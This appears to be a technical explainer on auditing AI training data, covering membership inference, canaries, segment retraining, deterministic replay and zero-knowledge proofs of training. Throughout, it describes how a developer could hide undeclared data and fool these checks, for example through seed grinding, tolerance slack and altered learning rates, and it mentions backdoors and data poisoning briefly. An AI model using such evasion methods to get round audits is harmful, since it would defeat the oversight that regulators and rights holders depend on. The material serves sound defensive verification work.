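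The simplest test uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, records with a low loss are on average more likely to be members. This pattern can fail for individual records. If the one-weight model has a weight of 4 after training on {1, 2, 3, 10}, and the loss is the squared distance from the weight, then 4 has a loss of 0 although it was never in the data, while 10, which was in the data, has a loss of 36. Large networks retain much more information about individual records, but they also predict an unseen record well if it is ordinary enough.

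An accuser therefore has to show that the test would rarely have accused an innocent developer. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for ordinary data nobody can show this. Let T(f, x) be the test's score for model f and record x, and let the test accuse the developer whenever the score falls in a set S. The false-positive rate is

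FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is a model trained without x.

The probability is over many possible training runs without x, but the accuser has only one model and doesn't know whether its training included x. To estimate the probability directly, the accuser would have to train new models without x, using the developer's other data and exact training procedure. Both are normally secret, and retraining a large model is too expensive anyway.

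Researchers have tried several ways around this, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. The most common is to run the test on records that can't have been in the training data, such as articles published after the data was collected. But newer articles mention newer events, so they may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. Even without that difference, the test's error rate on other records can differ from its error rate on x, the record in question. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model that hasn't trained on x has a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, and always has a loss of 1 on other unseen records. Treating a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would never lead to a false accusation over the other records, but would lead to one over x half the time.

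Another approach compares the published text with an unpublished version, such as an early draft of a news article. If the model predicts the published version better than the draft, that might suggest the developer trained on the published version. However, the developer may instead have trained on other websites that quoted or summarised the article. Researchers have also tried to select comparison records that match the suspected ones more closely. Zhang and colleagues think this can reduce the mismatch, but they also think the resulting test has little power and applies to few cases.

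A dataset commitment helps the accuser a little. If the developer opens the committed dataset and discloses its recipe, "trained without x" can be defined as trained on the committed data with that recipe. For a small model, a verifier could run that training many times and measure the false-positive rate directly. For a large model, this would still take too much compute.

Zhang and colleagues do accept membership tests when the data owner prepares for them in advance. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real number and on all the alternatives, and ranks them. If the developer never trained on the number, the model is independent of the random draw, and the real number is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it comes among the k lowest losses is then at most

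k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of possible values. With a billion possible numbers, a place among the lowest thousand has a chance of at most one in a million. This calculation requires no knowledge of the rest of the training data and no retraining. The publisher must have drawn the number at random, and must be able to show that it didn't choose the number after seeing the model's output.

Researchers call such planted records canaries. Watermarks work similarly. The owner adds a hidden random signal to the data before release and tests for it later. For a committed dataset, the verifier also has to check whether the canary or watermark reached the committed files through a copy of the article on another site. Neither method can help with documents that their owners released without a canary or watermark.

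### Text that the model reproduces

For unprepared data, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence, meaning that the accuser gets the model to output a long piece of the disputed text. They argue that a model not trained on the text would have a negligible chance of doing this, so the accuser doesn't need to estimate how such a model behaves.

The probability depends on the text. A language model writes one token at a time. If a model that had never seen a passage could predict each next token correctly half the time, its chance of getting 200 in a row would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. For a standard legal notice whose tokens it could predict 99% of the time, the chance would be about 13%. The passage should therefore be long and its wording hard to predict.

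If the model reproduces such a passage and the committed dataset doesn't contain it, that is strong evidence of undeclared data, but the verifier first has to rule out innocent explanations. The prompt may have included part of the passage, or the deployed system may have looked it up on the web. The committed dataset may also quote it, since a dataset without a certain novel can still hold reviews, study guides and forum posts that together contain its best-known pages. A sorted Merkle tree can prove that the novel isn't in the dataset as its own record, but it can't show whether a passage from the novel appears inside another record. The verifier has to search the text of the committed documents, and should also catch copies with small differences, such as scanning errors or changed punctuation.

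If the search finds nothing, the passage must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from an extra batch, the initial weights, or training after the declared run, and the output alone doesn't show which. A developer who openly started from another company's model could point to that model as the source. That might be a fair defence against a charge of lying, but the claim that the model learned only from the committed data would still be false.

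Failing to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Suppose, for illustration, that extraction succeeds on 1% of the texts a model was trained on and on one in a billion of those it wasn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the developer used the text by ten million, while a failure multiplies them by 0.99, which barely changes them.

A model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Even if it can repeat the text, the tester may not find the right prompt, or the developer may block answers that match known copyrighted works. Canary tests can also miss data that was used in training. The formula k/|X| limits how often the ranking test wrongly flags an innocent developer, but not how often it misses a guilty one.

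## Can an auditor find hidden data by retraining parts of the run?

A verifier who has the training transcript can retrain parts of the run on the declared data. If the developer also trained on undeclared records in those parts, the result should differ from the saved checkpoints. The verifier doesn't need to know what those records were, whereas canaries and extraction only work if the tester already has a text to look for.

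Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the run itself. Choi and colleagues note that a government checking every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. So the verifier repeats only some parts, and a developer who hides data hopes the verifier picks parts that don't reveal it.

### Proof-of-learning

The idea of keeping such a transcript comes from work on stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a model's owner to prove in a dispute that they had trained it. During training, the owner records which data went into each batch and saves the weights at regular intervals. A thief who copied only the finished weights has no such transcript. If the thief forges one, a judge can test it by choosing pairs of checkpoints and repeating the training steps between them. Jia and colleagues argued that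 working backwards from the finished weights to a valid transcript takes at least as much computation as training, but several later papers described attacks that got forged transcripts past the original scheme.

Unlike a thief, a developer who hides data knows all the random choices made during training and has the genuine checkpoints. Choi and colleagues reuse the training log from proof-of-learning and add tests designed for this stronger opponent.

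### Repeating one segment

The transcript contains a series of checkpoints, W₀, W₁ and so on up to the finished weights, and the steps between two neighbouring ones form a segment. To test segment i in the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the verifier starts from Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the segment's declared records, and gets weights Ŵᵢ. The error is

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

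The numerator is the distance between the verifier's result and the developer's checkpoint. The denominator is the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. Dividing by this average puts all segments on one scale, since some move the weights much further than others. A perfect match gives an error of 0, and the error cannot exceed 2.

In the one-weight model, each batch moves the weight halfway towards the batch's average. The developer starts from a checkpoint at 3 and trains on the declared batch (3, 7), which brings the weight to 4, then on the undeclared batch (9, 11), which brings it to 7. The verifier starts from the same checkpoint, trains on only the declared batch and gets 4, so the two results are 3 apart. The developer's run moved the weight by 4 and the verifier's moved it by 1, an average of 2.5, so the error is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2.

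Rounding differences between runs mean that even an honest segment of a real model rarely gives an error of exactly 0, so the verifier has to accept any error below some tolerance ε. *SciCheck* (2026), a more recent scheme for spot-checking training, has verifiers set ε using their own hardware. They train a model honestly, repeat segments of the training, and multiply the largest error by a safety margin. As in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer learns which segments the verifier will inspect only after committing to the checkpoints, in this case after each pass over the data.

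The tolerance protects honest developers, but it also lets a segment pass when an undeclared record moves the weights by less than ε.

### Why the data order has to depend on the data

Repeating a segment shows whether the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next. A forger could still look for a different dataset that leads through the same checkpoints, as the batches (2, 10) and (1, 9) did in the one-weight model. For a neural network, the effect of a batch depends on the weights at that point in training, so a forger has to know those weights before designing a batch that pushes them in a chosen direction.

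Choi and colleagues deny the forger this knowledge by deriving the seed from the hashes of all the records. If a forger replaces one record with a specially designed one, the seed changes, and with it the initial weights and the order of the entire dataset. The designed record lands in a different batch, and the model trains on it at weights the forger didn't design it for. Redesigning the record changes the seed again, so the forger can only guess, train and check, and even 20 records have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The 32-bit number that the developer may pick allows about four billion seeds for one dataset, which is plenty for honest experiments but far fewer than the number of possible orders.

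A forger might instead hope that honest training on a false dataset happens to end near the real weights. Choi and colleagues give an informal argument against this. In a typical network, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. A layer of 10 units therefore has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements, and real layers have thousands of units. Training from random initial weights is equally likely to end in any of these arrangements. If most of them lie far apart, as the argument assumes, a run with a new seed will almost never end near the real weights. The assumption fails in special cases, such as data so simple that every run ends with all weights at zero.

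The seed doesn't stop the developer from inserting extra batches between the declared ones, though.

### The memorisation test

A verifier who can repeat only a few segments needs some cheap check on the rest. Otherwise the developer could simply make up most of the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly overfits to what it has just read. They measure this by comparing the model's loss on a record d with its average loss on validation records, which the developer holds out of training:

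M(d, W) = (average validation loss at W) − (loss on d at W)

M for the records of segment i is highest on average at checkpoint Wᵢ, right after the model trained on them, and then declines as the model forgets them. The jump in M from Wᵢ₋₁ to Wᵢ shows the effect even more clearly. Measuring a loss takes less compute than training, and a sample of 1% of the records is enough, so the verifier can check every segment this way.

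The verifier can use the same measurements to check whether the developer followed the prescribed order. The verifier samples records from the segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training record. If the model had been trained on the data in a different order, about half would, and the chance of counting at least 70 out of 100 would be about 1 in 25,000. The test can identify a record's segment but not its batch, so the developer must save at least two checkpoints per pass over the data.

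It also gives an upper bound on how much declared data the developer skipped. Skipped records look like validation records, since the model was trained on neither. By definition, 10% of validation records fall in the bottom tenth of validation jumps. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the segment's records should fall in that range. So if the verifier finds only 0.4% there, the developer skipped at most about 4%. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this bound reliably separated complete segments from those missing even 5% of their data. It was too loose to be useful on the smallest model tested, which had 70 million parameters.

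These checks also expose a cruder fraud. The developer trains one model on clean data and another on secret data, then submits the early checkpoints of the first followed by the late checkpoints of the second. The weights jump abruptly at the join, and the later model shows no trace of the segments before it. If the developer smooths the jump by inserting averages of the two models as extra checkpoints, those checkpoints fail the memorisation test because training on the declared records did not produce them.

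But the test requires a record d to compute a loss on. The verifier has the declared records and can confirm that the model trained on them, but can't test undeclared records they don't have. Training on extra data also doesn't stop the model from memorising the declared data. A verifier who suspected a particular book could test it, but this is membership inference again, with the same difficulties.

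### What happened when the researchers hid data

To see which tests would catch an addition, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps and used about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They then cheated in the 1st, 10th or 18th segment, adding either 50% more data from OpenWebText (about 245 million tokens) or code from GitHub, a code-hosting site, equal to 5% of the segment's data (about 25 million tokens). They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

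The memorisation test, run on a 1% sample, found no difference between honest and dishonest segments, even when the dishonest ones used 50% extra data. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, did reveal the additions because it was suspiciously large at the affected segments. Retraining those segments on the declared data alone gave a result further from the reported checkpoint than honest repetitions were from one another.

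They also tried a smaller addition on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact data order. They added 1/32 more data, about 3%, from the same source as the declared data. Retraining again distinguished the segment with the added data. The weight changes showed a clear spike when the addition came in the middle of training.

These experiments did not test additions smaller than a few per cent of a segment. In the GPT-2 run, even the 5% addition was as long as a couple of hundred novels. In the published version of their paper, Choi and colleagues say that weight changes reveal a significant amount of extra data, or extra data from a different distribution.

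A developer who knows the tests can also try to keep the weight change normal. The developer could leave out one declared record for each undeclared one, so that the segment contains the right number of records. The memorisation test would then have to catch the omissions. The developer could also lower the affected segment's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, without reporting the change. Choi and colleagues mention this trick but didn't test whether it works without harming the model. Retraining at the reported learning rate should expose it, but only if the verifier retrains that segment.

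### The cost and the odds

Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on a 1% sample of the segment's records at two checkpoints, on an equal number of validation records, and on an equal number of records from the whole training set. That makes four losses per sampled record, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on a record, so the total is

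4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

This covers the memorisation tests, which can't detect additions, and excludes retraining, which can. Retraining two of the 18 segments costs another 11%.

The full protocol retrains every segment that looks suspicious, plus some at random. The random ones matter because a developer who adds data to every segment raises all the weight changes together, and then no single segment stands out. Suppose the developer has kept all the cheap tests quiet, so that only the random choice can catch them. If k of the 18 segments contain undeclared data and the verifier retrains q of them, the chance of hitting at least one is

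1 − C(18 − k, q) / C(18, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q segments from n. With two retrained segments and one affected, this is 1 − 136/153, or about 11%. If nine are affected, it is 1 − 36/153, or about 76%.

| Segments retrained | Cost of retraining | 1 affected | 3 affected | 9 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11% | 31% | 76% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% | 73% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% | 90% | over 99.9% |

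These figures are upper limits because they assume that a retrained segment always fails if it contains undeclared data. If only one segment is affected, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the verifier retrains. For at least a 95% chance, the verifier would have to retrain all 18 segments.

More frequent checkpoints also help, because the same hidden data makes up a larger share of a shorter segment. If the developer saved one every 100 steps, there would be 180 segments, and retraining 20 of them would still catch a single affected one only 11% of the time. But the 25 million tokens of GitHub code that made up 5% of a long segment would make up 50% of a short one. The developer would have to accept a much larger jump in the weights or spread the data over more segments, and either would make detection more likely. The drawback is that there would be ten times as many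 checkpoints to store.

Random retraining is therefore good at catching a large undeclared corpus used through much of the training, but poor at catching a short burst of undeclared data. So Choi and colleagues' method can't yet detect a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which it may not be able to get if the developer uses unusual or very expensive machines. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then repeat the segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at closer intervals, so that the verifier could narrow the check until it was small enough to run.

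The largest practical obstacle may be that the developer has to give the verifier the data, the code and every checkpoint, which largely defeats the purpose of publishing a commitment instead of the dataset. The developer could hand over only hashes and supply the full files on a secure cluster during the check, but someone still has to be trusted with that cluster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a version for fine-tuning in which customers recompute chosen blocks of the work inside trusted hardware. This version also compares numbers within a tolerance.

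### Removing the tolerance

If honest repetitions of a segment always gave identical weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero, compare hashes, and detect almost any undeclared record in that segment. Deterministic settings produce identical weights only when both runs use the same type of GPU.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses this problem by having the developer compute at a higher precision than the model needs and round after each operation, such as one layer of the network. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 1.23499 and another gets 1.23501, rounding to two decimals gives 1.23 and 1.24, and the runs diverge from there.

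The developer therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the verifier copies it. The log marks results far from a boundary as ones to ignore, because copying every decision would cause new errors. For example, if the developer got 1.23001 and rounded down to 1.23, a verifier who got 1.22999 and also rounded down would end at 1.22.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The main weakness is the size of the logs, which for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. If the logs grew in proportion to the data, the 8.8-billion-token run of Choi and colleagues would need about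 350 terabytes. The verifier used fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions, so the logs could be smaller, but nobody can yet predict which decisions the verifier will need.

A dishonest developer could also falsify the log to steer the rounding. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little power, since it only allows a choice among models that were trained on the declared data and differ in a few roundings.

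### Settling disputes over a full rerun

Exact results also let a challenger and a judge divide the work of checking a run. In the "optimistic" scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, people accept the developer's model unless someone challenges it. The challenger repeats the entire run and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints. If the root matches the developer's, the developer trained as declared. Otherwise, the two compare hashes down the tree until they find two consecutive checkpoints where they agree on the earlier one but not the later one. For 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between those two checkpoints to see who is wrong.

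This method catches even one hidden record in one batch, which retraining randomly chosen parts of the run would probably miss. It works as long as at least one challenger is honest, but that challenger has to repeat the entire training run.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a related scheme for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. The customer gives the same job to two or more companies. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first training step where the runs diverge, and then the first operation within that step that differs, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee computes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. During the dispute, the companies have to repeat parts of their runs to produce more closely spaced hashes. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this adds less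 than 6% to the computation.

The scheme by Arun and colleagues guarantees the correct result if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee accepts a wrong result. Using the scheme to check a developer's claim about its own data would require a second organisation with enough computing power to repeat the run and permission to see all the data. That organisation would also have to be independent, because two reruns by companies under the developer's influence would prove nothing.

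Their scheme uses a software library called RepOps, which makes every type of hardware carry out the additions in the same order, so the scheme doesn't need rounding logs. On a single A100 GPU, RepOps made training a one-billion-parameter Llama model about 60% slower.

### The largest test so far

Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it to train a whole language model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call this model the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash of the training state after each of the 80,957 steps, and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

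Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary machine, including a laptop with an Apple chip, and should get the same bits as the cluster did. This requires a data order that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, though in most training software it does. Donaghy and colleagues define a single stream of text from which each GPU takes its share. The replay processes each GPU's share in turn and adds up the results in the same order as the cluster did.

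Exactness made training much slower. Even without hashing, the software ran about five times slower than an optimised version of the same training in PyTorch, the standard framework. With a hash at every step, the cluster processed about 169,000 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1.14 million. This slowdown is far larger than the 60% that Arun and colleagues measured on one GPU, though the baselines differ. *OVIG* cites this kind of overhead as a reason exact replay is hard to use in ordinary, highly optimised training. Partly because of the slowdown, Gensyn trained on a tenth as much data as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and its model scored lower on average (25.4 against 31.9).

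The single hash at the end of the run fixes what Gensyn says happened. Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", but that proof has to come from people who replay the steps and get the same values. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps until they have covered the whole run, which would mean repeating the work of 48 GPUs over 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. The paper describes the software for this but gives no results from outside auditors. Auditors would also have to rely on RepOps, the same proprietary Gensyn library that the original run used.

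Until the volunteers cover every step, their chance of finding hidden data again depends on which steps they sample. If Gensyn had added undeclared data in 100 of the steps, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one. If it had added data in only one step, the chance would be 1.2%. Exact replay makes each check far more sensitive, since one extra record is enough to change the hash, but someone still has to replay a step where data was added.

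## What does a full zero-knowledge proof of training establish, and what does it cost?

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step of a run, and the developer can publish it without revealing the data or the weights. By contrast, a verifier who checks a run by retraining has to see the data, and one who repeats only some of the steps may miss those that used undeclared records. The proof requires an enormous amount of extra computation, which has limited full proofs to small models and to fine-tuning that changes a small part of a larger one.

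### The proved statement

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, formalised this kind of proof in 2023. If s is the seed for the random choices in training, the developer proves knowledge of secret values that satisfy three equations:

```
Public:  com_D, com_W, Train
Secret:  D, W, s, ρ, σ
Claim:   com_D = Commit(D; ρ)
         com_W = Commit(W; σ)
         W = Train(D, s)
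```

Train is a public description of the procedure. It includes the architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size, and the rule for deriving the initial weights and data order from the seed. Because everyone can read it, a developer can't hide documents inside it as constants.

An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes. Knowledge soundness means that a developer can't feasibly produce one without knowing secret values that make all three lines true. The verifier learns that the claim is true and nothing more about D, W or s.

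The claim is a mathematical relation between a dataset and a model, and it contains no record of what the developer did. A developer who trained the averaging model on {1, 2, 3, 10} could truthfully prove the claim for {3, 4, 5}, which gives the same weight. For a large neural network, the developer would need a clean dataset that leads to exactly the same weights, and the batches researchers have forged only come close. So the proof supports a slightly different claim about training, that the committed data would produce these weights with this seed and procedure.

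### One training step inside a proof

Proof systems can't check an ordinary training program directly. The developer first has to rewrite each step as a circuit, a fixed set of equations that use only addition and multiplication on whole numbers. Take the one-weight model that moves halfway towards the average of a two-record batch. A step from weight w to weight w′ on the records a and b satisfies

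4w′ = 2w + a + b

The batch (4, 8) takes the weight from 0 to 3, and 12 = 0 + 12. The batch (3, 7) then takes it from 3 to 4, and 16 = 6 + 10.

A step of a real network needs vastly more equations, but they do four jobs, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines in one proof per step:

1. Open the batch: the records at the positions chosen for this step have Merkle paths that lead to the published root.
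2. Check the forward pass: the old weights, applied to those records, give the stated predictions and loss.
3. Check the backward pass: the stated gradient follows from the loss, layer by layer from the last to the first.
4. Check the update: the optimizer's rule turns the old weights, the old optimizer state and the gradient into the new ones, whose hash the next step takes as its starting point.

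Both jobs use the same secret values for the records, so a developer can't open ten records and train on eleven, which Merkle paths alone would allow.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication. These systems check it without repeating it by using the sumcheck protocol, which treats a long sum of products as a statement about a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false statement almost always fails at a randomly chosen point. A sum of about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, bounds the chance that a false sum passes at m·d/|F|, where m is the number of rounds and |F| is the number of possible points, about 2²⁵⁴. For 40 rounds and a degree of 3, that is less than one in 10⁷⁴.

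Other operations don't reduce to addition and multiplication so easily. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handle it by having the developer also commit to the absolute value z′ of each input z and to a bit b, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Multiplication is then enough:

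z = z′(2b − 1)  and  ReLU(z) = z′b

For z = −5, the developer commits to z′ = 5 and b = 0, and the equations give −5 and 0. The backward pass multiplies the gradient at that point by the same b.

Language models use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. To prove that an exponential was computed correctly, the developer proves that its input and output appear as a pair in a public table. A single table covering every possible input would need about 10²⁴ entries, so *VeriLoRA* splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit in its own table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

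Division requires rounding. For ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, express "b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number" as

2a + c = 2c·b + r,  where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 9 divided by 4, the equation is 22 = 8·2 + 6, so b is 2. Rounding down would need a simpler equation, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest number made trained models up to 11% more accurate.

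### Combining thousands of steps into one proof

If the developer published a separate proof for each step, the verifier would have to check thousands of them and confirm that each step started where the previous one ended. Recursion avoids this. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can include it in a circuit. The proof for step i then covers two facts:

- A valid proof exists that the earlier steps lead from W₀ to Wᵢ₋₁.
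- Step i leads from Wᵢ₋₁ to Wᵢ.

Each proof also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier only has to check the last one. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called Kaizen. After each training step, Kaizen outputs a commitment to the current weights and a proof that covers the whole run so far. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes the verifier 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) reduced this to 165 kilobytes and 20 milliseconds for recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads text one symbol at a time.

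The developer can also combine proofs in pairs, as in a Merkle tree. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does this. A tree for 18,000 steps would take 15 levels. Many machines can prove different steps at the same time, because the developer already knows all the intermediate weights once training has finished. Knowing these weights also lets Sun and colleagues stack the same operation from many layers and steps, in no particular order, into one large calculation and prove it once.

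### Why data addition fails

Suppose the developer of the one-weight model has committed to the records 4, 8, 3 and 7, but also trains on the undeclared batch (9, 11), which moves the weight from 4 to 7. The developer wants a proof for the final weight of 7 and could try three things.

The developer could hide the extra batch inside the second declared step by claiming that the batch (3, 7) took the weight from 3 to 7, but the equation for that step would require 28 to equal 16. The developer could instead declare a third step on (9, 11). Its equation holds, since 28 = 8 + 20, but 9 and 11 have no Merkle path to the published root. Or the developer could prove only the two honest steps and still publish a commitment to 7. Those steps end at 4, so the last line of the claim fails.

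The same reasoning applies to a single record in one batch of a real run. Retraining random parts of the run would probably miss it, but a full proof checks every step.

Approximation weakens this slightly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* replaces some functions with simpler ones and accepts each new weight if it lies within

τ = δ + ε

of the calculated value, where δ is the allowed error of the simpler functions and ε is the allowed rounding error. A developer could use this slack to add the effect of an undeclared record, as long as it moved no weight by more than τ in any one step. A smaller τ leaves less room but needs a larger circuit and therefore more computation. Exact systems have no such slack.

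### What the statement leaves out

The proof establishes only the statement that the developer and verifier specified, and they can easily leave out several parts of a claim like "this model learned only from licensed text."

A proof of training may not establish where the initial weights came from. It can do so by deriving them from the seed, but many developers start from an existing model. ZkAudit accepts either random initial weights or a public pre-trained model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* always starts from a public model with hash h₀ and proves that the declared fine-tuning leads from h₀ to the final hash. That proof doesn't cover how the public model was made. If its makers trained it on pirated novels, the fine-tuned model may be able to reproduce them, and the proof will still be valid.

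In that kind of fine-tuning, called LoRA, nearly all of the model is inherited. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, beside them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter contains 65,536 trainable numbers, while the frozen matrix contains 16.8 million. The adapter's small size makes the proof practical, which is why *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls LoRA the natural starting point for training proofs. But the proof covers only the data used to train the adapter, so the verifier gets no guarantee about the data used to train the frozen weights.

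A developer can also train many models with different seeds and prove only the one it likes best, since each of them would have a valid proof. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained a reference model and 1,000 others that differed only in the seed. By choosing among them, a developer could reverse up to 13.4% of the confident predictions, meaning those with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55.

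Undeclared data can influence a model this way without appearing in a batch, because the developer can use it to decide which candidate to keep. A choice among 1,000 models carries at most about ten bits of information, which is far too little to store a document but could be enough to make a credit model reject one particular applicant.

Tan and colleagues consider several ways to choose the seed and find a drawback in each. If the verifier picks it, each new verifier may want a different one, and the developer would have to retrain each time. A public source of random numbers adds an outside party that everyone must trust. If the developer computes the seed by hashing the dataset commitment, it can keep changing the commitment's random value ρ until it gets a seed it likes. Hashing the dataset itself, as Choi and colleagues do, prevents this, but the developer must then prove in zero knowledge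 that the seed matches the secret data, which adds considerable work. ZkAudit takes the data order from public, timestamped random numbers.

The claim also covers only the model committed to in com_W, so it doesn't establish that the model answering users' questions is W. Garg and colleagues suggest that a customer could ask for a separate proof that an answer came from the committed model. Such proofs exist but are slow. According to *VeriLoRA*, the fastest system for GPT-2 takes just under 25 seconds per proof.

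Finally, the proof takes the committed records as given. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data, meaning data that someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave. An auditor can use ZkAudit to check whether any record matches a list of copyrighted works, but nobody can write a function that determines from a text file alone whether its owner consented to its use.

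### Checking the finished model instead of the run

The most direct way to prove W = Train(D, s) is to prove every training step. For some models, the developer can instead use the committed data to prove that the finished model is correct, without proving each training step.

*ZKBoost* does this for XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data such as loan records. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree sends each record left or right at a series of thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Building a tree requires a search for the best thresholds, and proving that search would take a lot of computation. *ZKBoost* instead runs all the committed records through the finished trees, adds up the errors at every node, and checks that each threshold was the best available and that each leaf holds the number the errors imply.

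These checks pass if and only if training on the committed data would have produced exactly those trees, so this is still a full proof of training. The developer can also prove many trees at once, because the earlier trees' predictions are already known. When the researchers applied a simpler version to random forests, a related method, it was three to six times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system.

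Tan and colleagues use the same idea for models whose loss function is strongly convex, which roughly means that it is shaped like a bowl. A bowl has a single lowest point, so for a given dataset there is exactly one best model, w*. The developer proves that its model w is in the "optimum vicinity", meaning within a distance ε of w*. Nobody needs to compute w* for this, because

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m

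Here ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss at w, and m measures how steeply the bowl curves. The gradient is zero at the lowest point, so a model with a small gradient must be close to that point. The value of m is hard to calculate, but developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. With this penalty, m is at least λ, so the verifier can use λ instead.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, the committed records are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is half the average squared distance between w and those records. The best weight is 2, the gradient is w − 2, and m is 1. A developer who also trained on an undeclared 10 would get a weight of 4, where this gradient is 2. The proof could then show only that the weight is within 2 of the optimum, and a verifier who requires ε = 0.1 would reject the model. If the undeclared record were 2.2 instead, the weight would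 be 2.05 and the model would pass.

This statement doesn't include a seed, so a developer can't gain much by trying many seeds. In tests on five datasets, models within the required distance kept nearly all of the best model's confident predictions. The amount of computation the proof needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and one form of the circuit was up to 246 times smaller than the circuit for a proof covering the whole run.

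The method needs a loss with a single lowest point. Linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines (another simple type of classifier) can meet this condition, and Tan and colleagues tested the last two. They also cite ways to rewrite the training of some neural networks as convex problems, including some networks with the attention layers that language models use. But developers don't train language models this way. The usual loss has many low points, so a gradient near zero doesn't show that the model is the one the committed data would have produced.

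### Measured costs

In the first practical test, Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. Ordinary training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds for the training and another 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, plus a preparatory phase that they didn't time. Even without that phase, the proof took more than 4,000 times as long as the training. The developer can reuse the data checks when training another model on the same data. Other researchers had earlier tried a different proof system, which ran out of memory on a linear model with 2,000 records.

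Later systems moved on to neural networks. Most of them report the time to prove one training step:

| System | Model | Proving time for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | 8-layer network, 10 million weights, 64 images | under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights, 16 images | 15 minutes |
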